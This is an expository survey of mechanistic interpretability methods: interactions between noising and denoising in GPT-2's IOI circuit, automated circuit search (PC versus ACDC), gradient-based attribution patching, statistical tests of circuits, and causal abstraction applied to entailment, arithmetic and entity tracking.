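Heimersheim and Nanda also give a hypothetical example of a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. The neuron is the only one of these that restores the behaviour when denoised alone, because its clean value already reflects both words. If only the head is denoised, the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace".

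### Why any component can interact

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that these cases arise for every component, because the residual stream creates a recanting witness for each one and lets it interact with whatever bypasses it. Later layers receive the sum of what the component wrote and what bypassed it, and they process that sum nonlinearly. Even a component in the last layer writes to a stream that the model rescales before it computes the logits. The component's effect can therefore depend on what else is in the stream.

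Let δ_M be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the output metric curves as the residual stream changes, averaged over the states between the clean and counterfactual runs. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass does not differ between the prompts, or if the two changes have additive effects on the output.

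Small changes to the inputs of AND and OR gates produce disproportionately small interactions, as Vig and colleagues found for attention weights. AND can be written as A × B and OR as A + B − A × B, where the product term is the interaction. If A and B each move from 0 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 1, the OR formula gives two separate effects of 0.1 and an interaction of only −0.01.

In larger tests, the agreement between the two effects varied widely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the ranking of components by pure indirect effect with their ranking by total indirect effect (which they call the natural indirect effect). The rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, so patching in either direction would have picked out almost the same components. For IOI in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so the two rankings had little in common.

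Researchers often test localization methods on transformers compiled from a known program, because this gives them a right answer to check against. But a method could score perfectly on these models and still fail on a trained network with backup components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions close to zero in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, probably in part because the compiler gives each step its own component and adds no spares. If each component passes its entire result to the next, restoring any one of them restores the output and corrupting any one destroys it, so noising and denoising agree.

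### Head by head in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a three-name prompt. Some of the results, in units of logit difference, are:

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
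| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |

Restoring head 9.9 in the counterfactual run helps the right answer more than restoring any other head, yet corrupting it in the clean run lowers the result by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 slightly improves the average result, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that it is harmful. An important component therefore does not always stay visible when it has backups. Wang and colleagues could still find 9.6 with path patching, which holds the other heads at their clean values so they can't compensate.

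Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect. Denoising underrates the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. The published circuit has 26 heads, and all nine of these rank in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only head 5.5 does by pure indirect effect. These heads track the repeated name. A three-name prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect unless the others are restored too.

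Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads together to find which ones interact, because a head's interaction score does not identify its partners. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine early heads behaved like AND gates, in that each head mattered less once the other was gone. The backup heads were less consistent. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were also ablated. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, including 10.10, hardly changed, even though their negative interactions suggest redundancy. The effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changed more than that of any backup head, from −1.25 to 0.27, so a good part of the apparent compensation may come from a head that stops opposing the right answer.

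Dependence between groups can also distort the usual test of a whole circuit. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A score that treats the fully ablated model as the worst case therefore sets its lower bound too high.

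Vaidyanathan and colleagues found partial redundancy in another circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Testing the MLPs separately therefore understates their combined effect, although this is not strict overdetermination because each MLP has a visible effect of its own.

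### Whether to remove the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against reporting only the pure indirect effect, even if the interaction does not belong to the component alone. In the IOI circuit, this would discard nearly everything the induction heads contribute. They treat a large interaction as a sign that the effect depends on the prompt or on other components, and that ranking components one at a time will miss part of the mechanism.

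They take this attitude from epidemiology, citing Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015). Statisticians had usually regarded the interaction as a complication in separating direct from indirect effects, but Ikram and VanderWeele argue that it can correspond to a recognizable biological process. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The whole effect is then interaction, as in an AND gate. When radiation damages the gonads, the effect on fertility is purely indirect, because the damage is permanent and causes infertility even after the exposure ends. The distinction matters to a doctor because removing the exposure after the damage has appeared would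 help only in the first case.

The comparison with networks is useful but imperfect. The mediator in the reflux example interacts with one known exposure, whereas a head interacts with everything that bypasses it. That may include a hundred other heads, some of which work with it and some of which replace it. Positive and negative interactions can partly cancel, so a score near zero does not prove independence, as head 10.2 shows. The epidemiological formula can reveal that a dependence exists, but finding its source takes further experiments.

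Heimersheim and Nanda arrived at the AND and OR cases without citing Pearl or VanderWeele, so researchers could have learned to patch in both directions from practice alone. The statistical work added a quantity that measures how far the two directions differ and can be compared across heads.

### Testing for dependence

The simplest precaution is to run both noising and denoising and report the difference. Doing both requires a real counterfactual prompt. Replacing an activation with its average allows a form of noising, but no prompt produces the average, so there is no matching run in which to restore the clean value. Results for individual prompts also matter, because for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean.

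Researchers can find backups by ablating a component they have already found and testing the remaining ones again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there is no obvious place to start. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all. Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise, though a search that adds one component at a time can still miss a pair that matters only jointly. Grouping heads by apparent role first reduces the number of tests, but this works only if the grouping is right.

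Researchers also need to vary the counterfactual prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the three-name prompts with ones made by symmetric token replacement, which exchanges a word for a similar one, the interactions almost disappeared and the two rankings nearly matched. But the new prompts also hid part of the mechanism, because all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second.

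Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing prompts by what they change. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes John the answer and moves the answer from the first name to the second. Exchanging all the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", also makes John the answer but leaves it in first place. A head that tracks only the position of the answer should respond to the first change but not to the second. They prefer narrow changes like these for exploring a model, but advise varying everything the hypothesis mentions when confirming a finished circuit.

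## Searching for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand and skipped some connections because they expected to find nothing there. An automatic search would apply the same rule to every connection. Researchers in *causal discovery*, a field that infers unknown causal graphs from data, had been writing such searches for decades. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and the philosopher Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991.

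### Inferring an unknown graph

Suppose a researcher has daily records from a town of whether there was a burglary (A), a burglar alarm (B), an earthquake (C) and a radio report of an earthquake (D). Burglaries and earthquakes both set off alarms, and earthquakes lead to radio reports:

A → B ← C → D

The researcher doesn't know this graph. PC recovers most of it from the records:

1. Connect every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
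2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Burglaries are no more common on days with earthquakes or radio reports, so A–C and A–D go.
3. Delete the edge between any two variables that become independent once a third is held fixed. Alarms are more common on days with a radio report, but if we look only at days with an earthquake, or only at days without one, the report says nothing more about alarms. B–D goes. With more variables, PC also tries holding two or more fixed.
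4. Find pairs that share a neighbour but have no edge between them. A and C share the neighbour B, and they were independent without holding B fixed. If B caused either of them, they would have been dependent, so both arrows must point into B.
5. Add any other arrows that follow from these. None do here.

The result is A → B ← C — D, with no arrow on the last edge because the records fit equally well whether C causes D or D causes C. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) uses the same four-variable graph to show that some models can't be distinguished by their independencies. Both versions predict that preventing burglaries would prevent alarms, but they differ on whether broadcasting a false report would cause an earthquake. Background knowledge settles the direction here, but other cases require an experiment.

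Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states them roughly as follows:

- *Causal Markov assumption*: if no common causes are missing from the set of variables, each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its immediate causes.
- *Causal faithfulness assumption*: there are no independencies except those that follow from the Markov assumption.

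This kind of faithfulness is unrelated to circuit faithfulness. The set of graphs that PC returns includes the true one if both assumptions hold, no common causes are missing, and every independence test gives the right answer. In practice, tests are sometimes wrong, and Spirtes warns that an early mistake can lead to later ones.

### Pruning a known graph

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It works as follows:

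1. Choose clean prompts, counterfactual prompts and a threshold τ. Run the counterfactual prompts and save the activations.
2. Write the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. Every edge starts in the circuit.
3. Begin at the output and take one incoming edge. Run the clean prompts with counterfactual values on this edge and on all the edges deleted so far.
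4. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's. If p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t and q(t) is the probability in the patched run, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)]. It is zero when the two distributions match.
5. Delete the edge for good if the average divergence rises by less than τ. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next earlier node, and continue back to the input.

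Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had found by hand, including GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of dates with a later year. For that circuit, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and the earlier researchers had already identified all 68. These edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC missed most of them.

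On the IOI task, one run of ACDC took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and returned nine heads, all from the published circuit of 26, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, but also included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

To summarize performance across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated edges in the published circuit from the rest. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. They also replaced the KL divergence with each task's own metric, such as the logit difference. In the table's docstring task, a small model has to continue the description of a Python function with the right variable name.

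| Task | Score with KL divergence | Score with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |

ACDC's score also depended on the replacement value. On two transformers compiled from known programs, it scored 0.679 and 0.200 when activations were replaced with counterfactual ones, but a perfect 1 on both when they were replaced with zeros. Conmy and colleagues point out that the published circuits used as the standard for the tasks in the table may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

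### How the two searches compare

| | PC | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | The variables | The whole graph |
| Starting point | An edge between every pair | Every connection in the network |
| Test | Are two variables independent in the data? | Does patching an edge change the output? |
| A deleted edge means | Neither variable directly causes the other | The connection exists but matters little on these prompts |
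| Result | A set of graphs that fit the data equally well | One subgraph for one behaviour |
| Guarantee | The true graph is in the set, if the assumptions hold | None comparable |

Both searches start with too many edges and delete the excess, and one deletion can affect the next. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when ACDC tested the heads within each layer in ascending order.

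The resemblance does not seem to come from borrowing. Conmy and colleagues cite Pearl but do not mention causal discovery, PC, Spirtes or Glymour. They credit causal scrubbing as their inspiration, a method that tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. They also compare ACDC with pruning methods, which remove parts of a network to make it smaller.

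PC would have worked poorly anyway, because each activation in a network is an exact function of earlier ones. If M = 2W and Y = M + 3W, then M and Y are both constant once W is fixed. An independence test would then show no remaining connection between them, even though M directly affects Y.

### Effects that cancel

According to Spirtes, causal inference often requires the assumption that separate mechanisms do not exactly cancel. Suppose W affects Y through M and also directly, in the opposite direction:

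- M = 2W + noise
- Y = M − 2W + noise

The two routes cancel, so W and Y are independent, and PC wrongly deletes the edge between them. Because W and Y still share the neighbour M, PC then draws an arrow from Y to M, although the true arrow runs from M to Y.

ACDC avoids part of this problem because it can patch each route separately. If there is no noise and W copies an input that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, Y is 0 on both prompts. Patching the edge from M to Y changes Y to −2, and patching the direct edge from W to Y changes it to 2, so a strict search keeps both edges. But patching the edge from the input to W changes both routes and leaves Y at 0, so ACDC deletes that edge and disconnects the whole mechanism from the input.

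A loose threshold causes a different error. Suppose we measure the distance between outputs and delete any edge that increases it by less than 2.5. The search first deletes the edge from M to Y, which moves Y from 0 to −2. It then deletes the direct edge too, because that brings Y back to 0.

If the routes cancel on every possible input, Y never changes, and it is fair to say there is no behaviour to explain. But a search that uses one narrow set of prompts will also delete mechanisms that cancel only on those prompts. Using KL divergence helps in one respect. It is never negative, so changes on different prompts cannot cancel in the average.

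Redundant components are a bigger problem for ACDC than for PC. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate and both output 1. ACDC deleted the first connection it tested, because the second kept the gate's output at 1, and then had to keep the second. If the two inputs varied independently, PC would find both connections, because the data would include cases where only one input was 1.

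### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, the shortcut mentioned earlier, avoids this by using the gradient, which measures how fast the output metric changes as an activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

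(counterfactual activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric at the clean activation

and keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

The score is exact if the metric changes linearly, but otherwise it can be far off. The table shows this for a network with a single activation a, which falls from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the counterfactual one, with either a² or a³ as the metric. It also includes two refinements.

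| Method | Change in a² | Change in a³ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patching | −1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −1.2 | −1.32 |
| Second-order correction | −1 | 0 |
| Second-order correction in two steps | −1 | −0.75 |

Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in the docstring model. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. Yet EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though ACDC uses patching itself and EAP only roughly approximates it. This may be partly because agreement with a hand-built circuit is an imperfect measure of success.

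EAP also cannot use the KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues recommend. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. An edge also scores zero under any other metric that is flat at the clean activation, even if the metric changes sharply further away.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with *integrated gradients*. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients computed at several blends of the clean and counterfactual inputs. They found that five blends were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and more faithful on many of the tasks. Circuits built from actual patching scores were still sometimes better than both. EAP and EAP-IG both found mostly the same components as the published circuits, even though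 they often differed in faithfulness, so Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace testing faithfulness.

Blending the inputs changes all the activations together, so an EAP-IG score does not estimate the effect of patching one edge alone. In Conmy and colleagues' OR gate, patching either input alone has no effect. But if both inputs fall from 1 to 0 with the blend, EAP-IG with five steps gives each a score of −0.4. It therefore finds both inputs, whereas ACDC finds only one.

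Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, aim for accurate estimates of single patches. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, then

error of attribution patching = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

and one more backward pass is enough to calculate the main term. Earlier corrections had looked at the nonlinearity of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mostly from later parts of the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

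They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

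On Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot, as it does for a³ in the example above, because the patch was too large for the approximation. On factual recall in Gemma, even five steps barely helped. The correction can still improve the ranking of individual components. In GPT-2, head 4.11, part of the published IOI circuit, ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

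To save computation, Zhang and Wang correct only the components where the main error term is large relative to the original estimate. On GPT-2's IOI task, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, even perfect estimates of single patches would miss redundant components, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their method does not address whether a circuit is complete or minimal.

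### Testing the circuit that a search returns

A search always returns something, so researchers need to know what it would return if there were no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues checked this by scrambling the weights of a trained network, which destroyed the behaviour but preserved general features such as the size of the activations. They then searched the scrambled network for circuits that reproduced the original network's predictions. Some of the pruning methods they compared with ACDC made progress, which suggests that those methods can find circuits that do not exist. ACDC seemed less prone to this.

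Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically independent of how well the full model does.
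- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. Among four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and later-year circuits failed every test. Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that the published circuits were far from random parts of the network. Removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they matched the model.

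The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly lower on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. All three tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a pass on a small set of prompts is weak evidence.

A circuit found on one sample of prompts may also differ from the circuit found on another, because an edge whose true effect is close to the threshold will sometimes be measured above it and sometimes below. In a step-by-step search such as ACDC, keeping or removing that edge can change the results for later edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2026) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and analyses the variance of EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang cite it as evidence that attribution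 methods are unstable when the prompts or settings change. A single diagram doesn't show this variation, so researchers could repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how often each edge appears.

Other researchers are trying to prove properties of the circuits they find. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan seek to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees, and in *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani and colleagues seek guarantees of stability.

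Zhang and Wang prove a limit on the error that remains after their correction, but the limit contains a constant that they could only estimate, by checking three points along each patch. With the estimated constant, the limit held for 95% of the cases they checked in Gemma-2-2B and 82% in GPT-2. A stable result can also be wrong. If ACDC always tests the inputs of an OR gate in the same order, it will delete the same one every time.

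## Writing down the algorithm the network is thought to run

An automatic search returns a list of components and connections, but a researcher still has to work out what they compute. Causal abstraction instead starts with a hypothesis about what the network computes. In the procedure Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021, the researcher first writes this hypothesis as a small causal model, called the high-level model. She then searches the network for parts that match the model's variables and checks the match with interventions.

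Researchers cannot determine which algorithm to hypothesize from the task alone. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, if only because one can always add useless steps. Researchers therefore tend to begin with tasks they know how to do themselves. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, note that people can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but cannot do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold. The first networks that Geiger and his co-authors studied in this way performed a language task for which linguists had already written down explicit procedures.

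### Compositional semantics and natural logic

Compositional semantics studies how the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the way they combine. Compositionality helps explain why anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy". A compositional theory derives a sentence's meaning by giving a value to every phrase in it, and each of these values can become a variable in a causal model.

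Natural logic applies the same approach to inference. It works directly on the words of a sentence, without first translating the sentence into a formula as textbook logic does. It replaces a word with a more general or more specific one and tracks how the surrounding words affect the inference. For example, "some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no" reverses the direction, so "no animals bark" entails "no dogs bark". Logicians call the first kind of context upward monotone and the second downward monotone.

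The logician Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia, whose dissertation appeared in 1991, worked out how to track these directions through the grammar of a sentence. In the late 2000s, Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning at Stanford turned natural logic into algorithms for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. They used seven relations between phrases, including equivalence, entailment in either direction and several kinds of opposition. Thomas Icard and Lawrence Moss worked on the mathematics of monotonicity and surveyed the field in 2013. Geiger and his co-authors cite all these researchers.

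### Negation as a causal model

The 2020 study of "dance" and "move" dealt with a simple case, in which the only word that reverses the direction is "not". The algorithm that Geiger and colleagues wrote finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if "not" is present. They credit Icard with the insight that such a program can be treated as a causal model. With numbers in place of labels, the model is:

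- L = 1 if the first word entails the second, and −1 if the second entails the first
- N = −1 if the sentences contain "not", and 1 otherwise
- O = L × N

An output of 1 means that the first sentence entails the second. An output of −1 means that the second entails the first but not vice versa, which the task labels "neutral".

| First → second | L | N | O | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dance → move | 1 | 1 | 1 | Entailment |
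| move → dance | −1 | 1 | −1 | Neutral |
| not dance → not move | 1 | −1 | −1 | Neutral |
| not move → not dance | −1 | −1 | 1 | Entailment |

Suppose we run the model on the last pair but give L its value from the first pair. O changes from 1 to −1. If the model is right, the same swap in the network will change the answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

Writing out the variables also shows which swaps are informative. If the chosen location in the network held the final answer O instead of L, the same swap would leave the answer at "entailment", because O is 1 in both pairs. Putting the activation from the first pair into the second could not distinguish these hypotheses, since both predict "entailment". Distinguishing them requires a swap between a negated pair and one without negation.

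### Lexical entailment and negation in BERT

To test the model, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs. They took sentences from SNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word relations. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". In 1,202 pairs, the replaced noun is within the scope of "not".

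After training on SNLI alone, BERT gave the right label for 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with it, as if "not" were missing. BERT had little chance to learn otherwise from SNLI, where only 38 examples have negation in both sentences. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it scored 90% on negated pairs whose exchanged nouns had not appeared in that training. This suggests that BERT had learned a general rule about "not", but accuracy could not show whether it computed the relation between the nouns as a separate step.

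The researchers considered 36 locations in BERT, three tokens in each of 12 layers. After some trial runs, they chose the layer 3 activation at the noun in the second sentence and swapped it between every pair of examples, which took about 7 million interventions. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. They report four such groups, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸.

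The largest group is still less than 4% of the dataset, and it includes only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. But the criterion was strict, because more than 9,000 swaps had to succeed within that group, and a single failure excluded an example. The search for groups was also approximate, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs. The result supports the claim that BERT computes the lexical relation at this location for some families of words. It is weaker evidence about negation, because the experiment moved only L and included no search for a location that holds N.

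### Sentences with quantifiers

The 2021 study used a larger natural-logic model and a dataset from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019). The dataset's sentences have the form "every baker eats no bread", with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation, and the quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". The model aligns the two sentences and works up a tree. It combines the relation between the nouns with the relation between the adjectives to get the relation between the noun phrases, and continues until it has the relation between the whole sentences.

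Like "not", "every" reverses the direction of entailment for the noun phrase after it. "Every baker eats bread" entails "every angry baker eats bread", even though "angry baker" entails "baker". If we reverse the relation between these noun phrases and change nothing else, the model's answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral".

Geiger and colleagues trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. On the hardest test, BERT scored 88.50% and the BiLSTM 46.32%. They then tested one phrase of the tree at a time, using a simplified model with one intermediate variable, the relation for that phrase. For each phrase and location, they swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group in which the result of every swap matched the model's. Each group had to include at least one swap that should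 change the answer, since otherwise a location with no effect could pass.

For almost every phrase, the causal model held on a substantial group of examples in BERT and on a much smaller one in the BiLSTM. The best location for the object noun phrase was in layer 4, at the object's adjective in the first sentence. Classifiers trained to read the same relation from the activations succeeded at nearly every location tested, so they were much less selective than swapping activations.

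BERT's training data included the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases, and without these extra examples its test score fell from 88.50% to 54.51%. The researchers had therefore trained the network on the intermediate results they later looked for. Their study is good evidence that a general-purpose network can organize its computation along the lines of a linguistic theory, but weaker evidence that networks do so without such training. The researchers also tested each phrase separately, so the successes could come from different examples, and BERT might not compute the whole tree on any one sentence.

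In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), researchers used the same model more deliberately, training BERT to make its swaps match one of the tree's variables. When they placed the variable in layer 6 or later, BERT was nearly perfect on both the task and the swaps.

### From entailment to arithmetic and entity tracking

Other hypotheses came from tasks with simpler steps. The 2021 paper introduced the method with a network that adds x and y and then adds z. A 2023 study tested whether the language model Alpaca checks a price against an upper and a lower limit. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Meta's language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If it does so for months, it should compute 10 + 5 = 15 as an intermediate value when asked which month comes five months after October. A calculation that wraps around at 12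 would skip that value.

Entity tracking is closer to language. A prompt lists ten facts such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a cup. In 2025, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested the hypothesis that a language model finds the position of the matching fact in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, the position.

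Like the linguistic hypotheses, each of these has intermediate values computed from parts of the input, and predicts what should happen when one value comes from another input. Researchers also still build prompts from templates so that corresponding words appear in the same places. The quantified sentences even contained empty tokens for this purpose. But the newer hypotheses have less independent support. Linguists developed natural logic to explain inferences across a wide range of sentences, while a hypothesis about adding three numbers mostly describes how a person might do that one task.

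### Whether networks use human algorithms

Even a well-supported theory of language may be wrong about how a network works. Natural logic explains which inferences are valid, but a network could reach the same answers by steps that nobody has thought of, or use different steps for different inputs.

The early studies dealt with this by reporting the examples on which a hypothesis held. But a partial fit is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that predicts 70% of swaps correctly is mostly right or completely misleading. To address this, they compared several candidates. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and wrote seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable: X, Y, Z, one of the three pairwise sums, or the total. For each layer, they used distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable is represented, to find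 the best match for each model.

The models with separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the model with the total fitted. Between those layers, X + Y fitted better than the other two pairwise sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use Z when processing Y. But the change was gradual, and none of the informative models fitted these layers completely. The model with the total fitted perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial, because its fit shows only that the activations contain enough information to determine the answer.

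The researchers therefore *combine* models by assigning different inputs to different models. For example, a combined model might use X + Y when X is at most 3, Y + Z when X is between 4 and 6, and the trivial model otherwise. They measure the strength of such a hypothesis by the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models, which is 60% in this example. To choose the groups, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each candidate model, they then collect the largest group of inputs they can find in which the share of successful swaps stays above a threshold. They assign the largest of these groups to its candidate model and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

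With thresholds of 90% or more, combined models explained more inputs than their parts did. A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), which a person could do by working out the bracket first or by rewriting the expression as X OR NOT Y. When every swap had to succeed, one combined model covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs, while its parts covered at most half. Another combined model covered 88%. When 80% of swaps had to succeed, single models already covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

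A combined model has more freedom to fit the results, since the researchers assign the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed. It would be more convincing if a rule could predict in advance which inputs belong to which model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by training classifiers to recognize the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. They applied this method to entity tracking in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google. The position hypothesis worked mainly for the first three facts in the list and the last one. On new prompts, it reached 90% interchange intervention accuracy on the inputs selected by a classifier based on position. Accuracy rose to 98% when the classifier used sparse autoencoder features instead, so position does not fully explain where the hypothesis works.

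High accuracy within a group can also be uninformative. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also score well on such swaps.

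### Generating hypotheses automatically

Comparing and combining models cannot reveal an algorithm that no researcher has written down. Some work from 2026 tries to find one by studying the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute (A AND B) OR C, and began with a high-level model that contained only the output. At one location, this model predicted 78% of swaps correctly. The inputs split into two groups according to whether A AND B was true, which suggested adding A AND B as a variable. A second round separated A from B. The result also favoured (A AND B) OR C over (A OR C) AND (B OR C), which always gives the same answer. Still, the researchers had designed the task and knew which conditions to look for when they interpreted the groups. They describe their method as a structured search within a given task, and say that hypotheses with several interacting variables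 may be harder to find.

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level system. They assume that the system's many variables affect one another through a few hidden factors, and that each factor has at least one input and one output that it shares with no other factor. They prove that such factors form a valid high-level model. In simulations with known factors, the learned factors correlated with the true ones at 0.83 on average when at least some mechanisms were linear, and at 0.63 when none were. The method does not name the factors, so a person still has to work out what each one represents.

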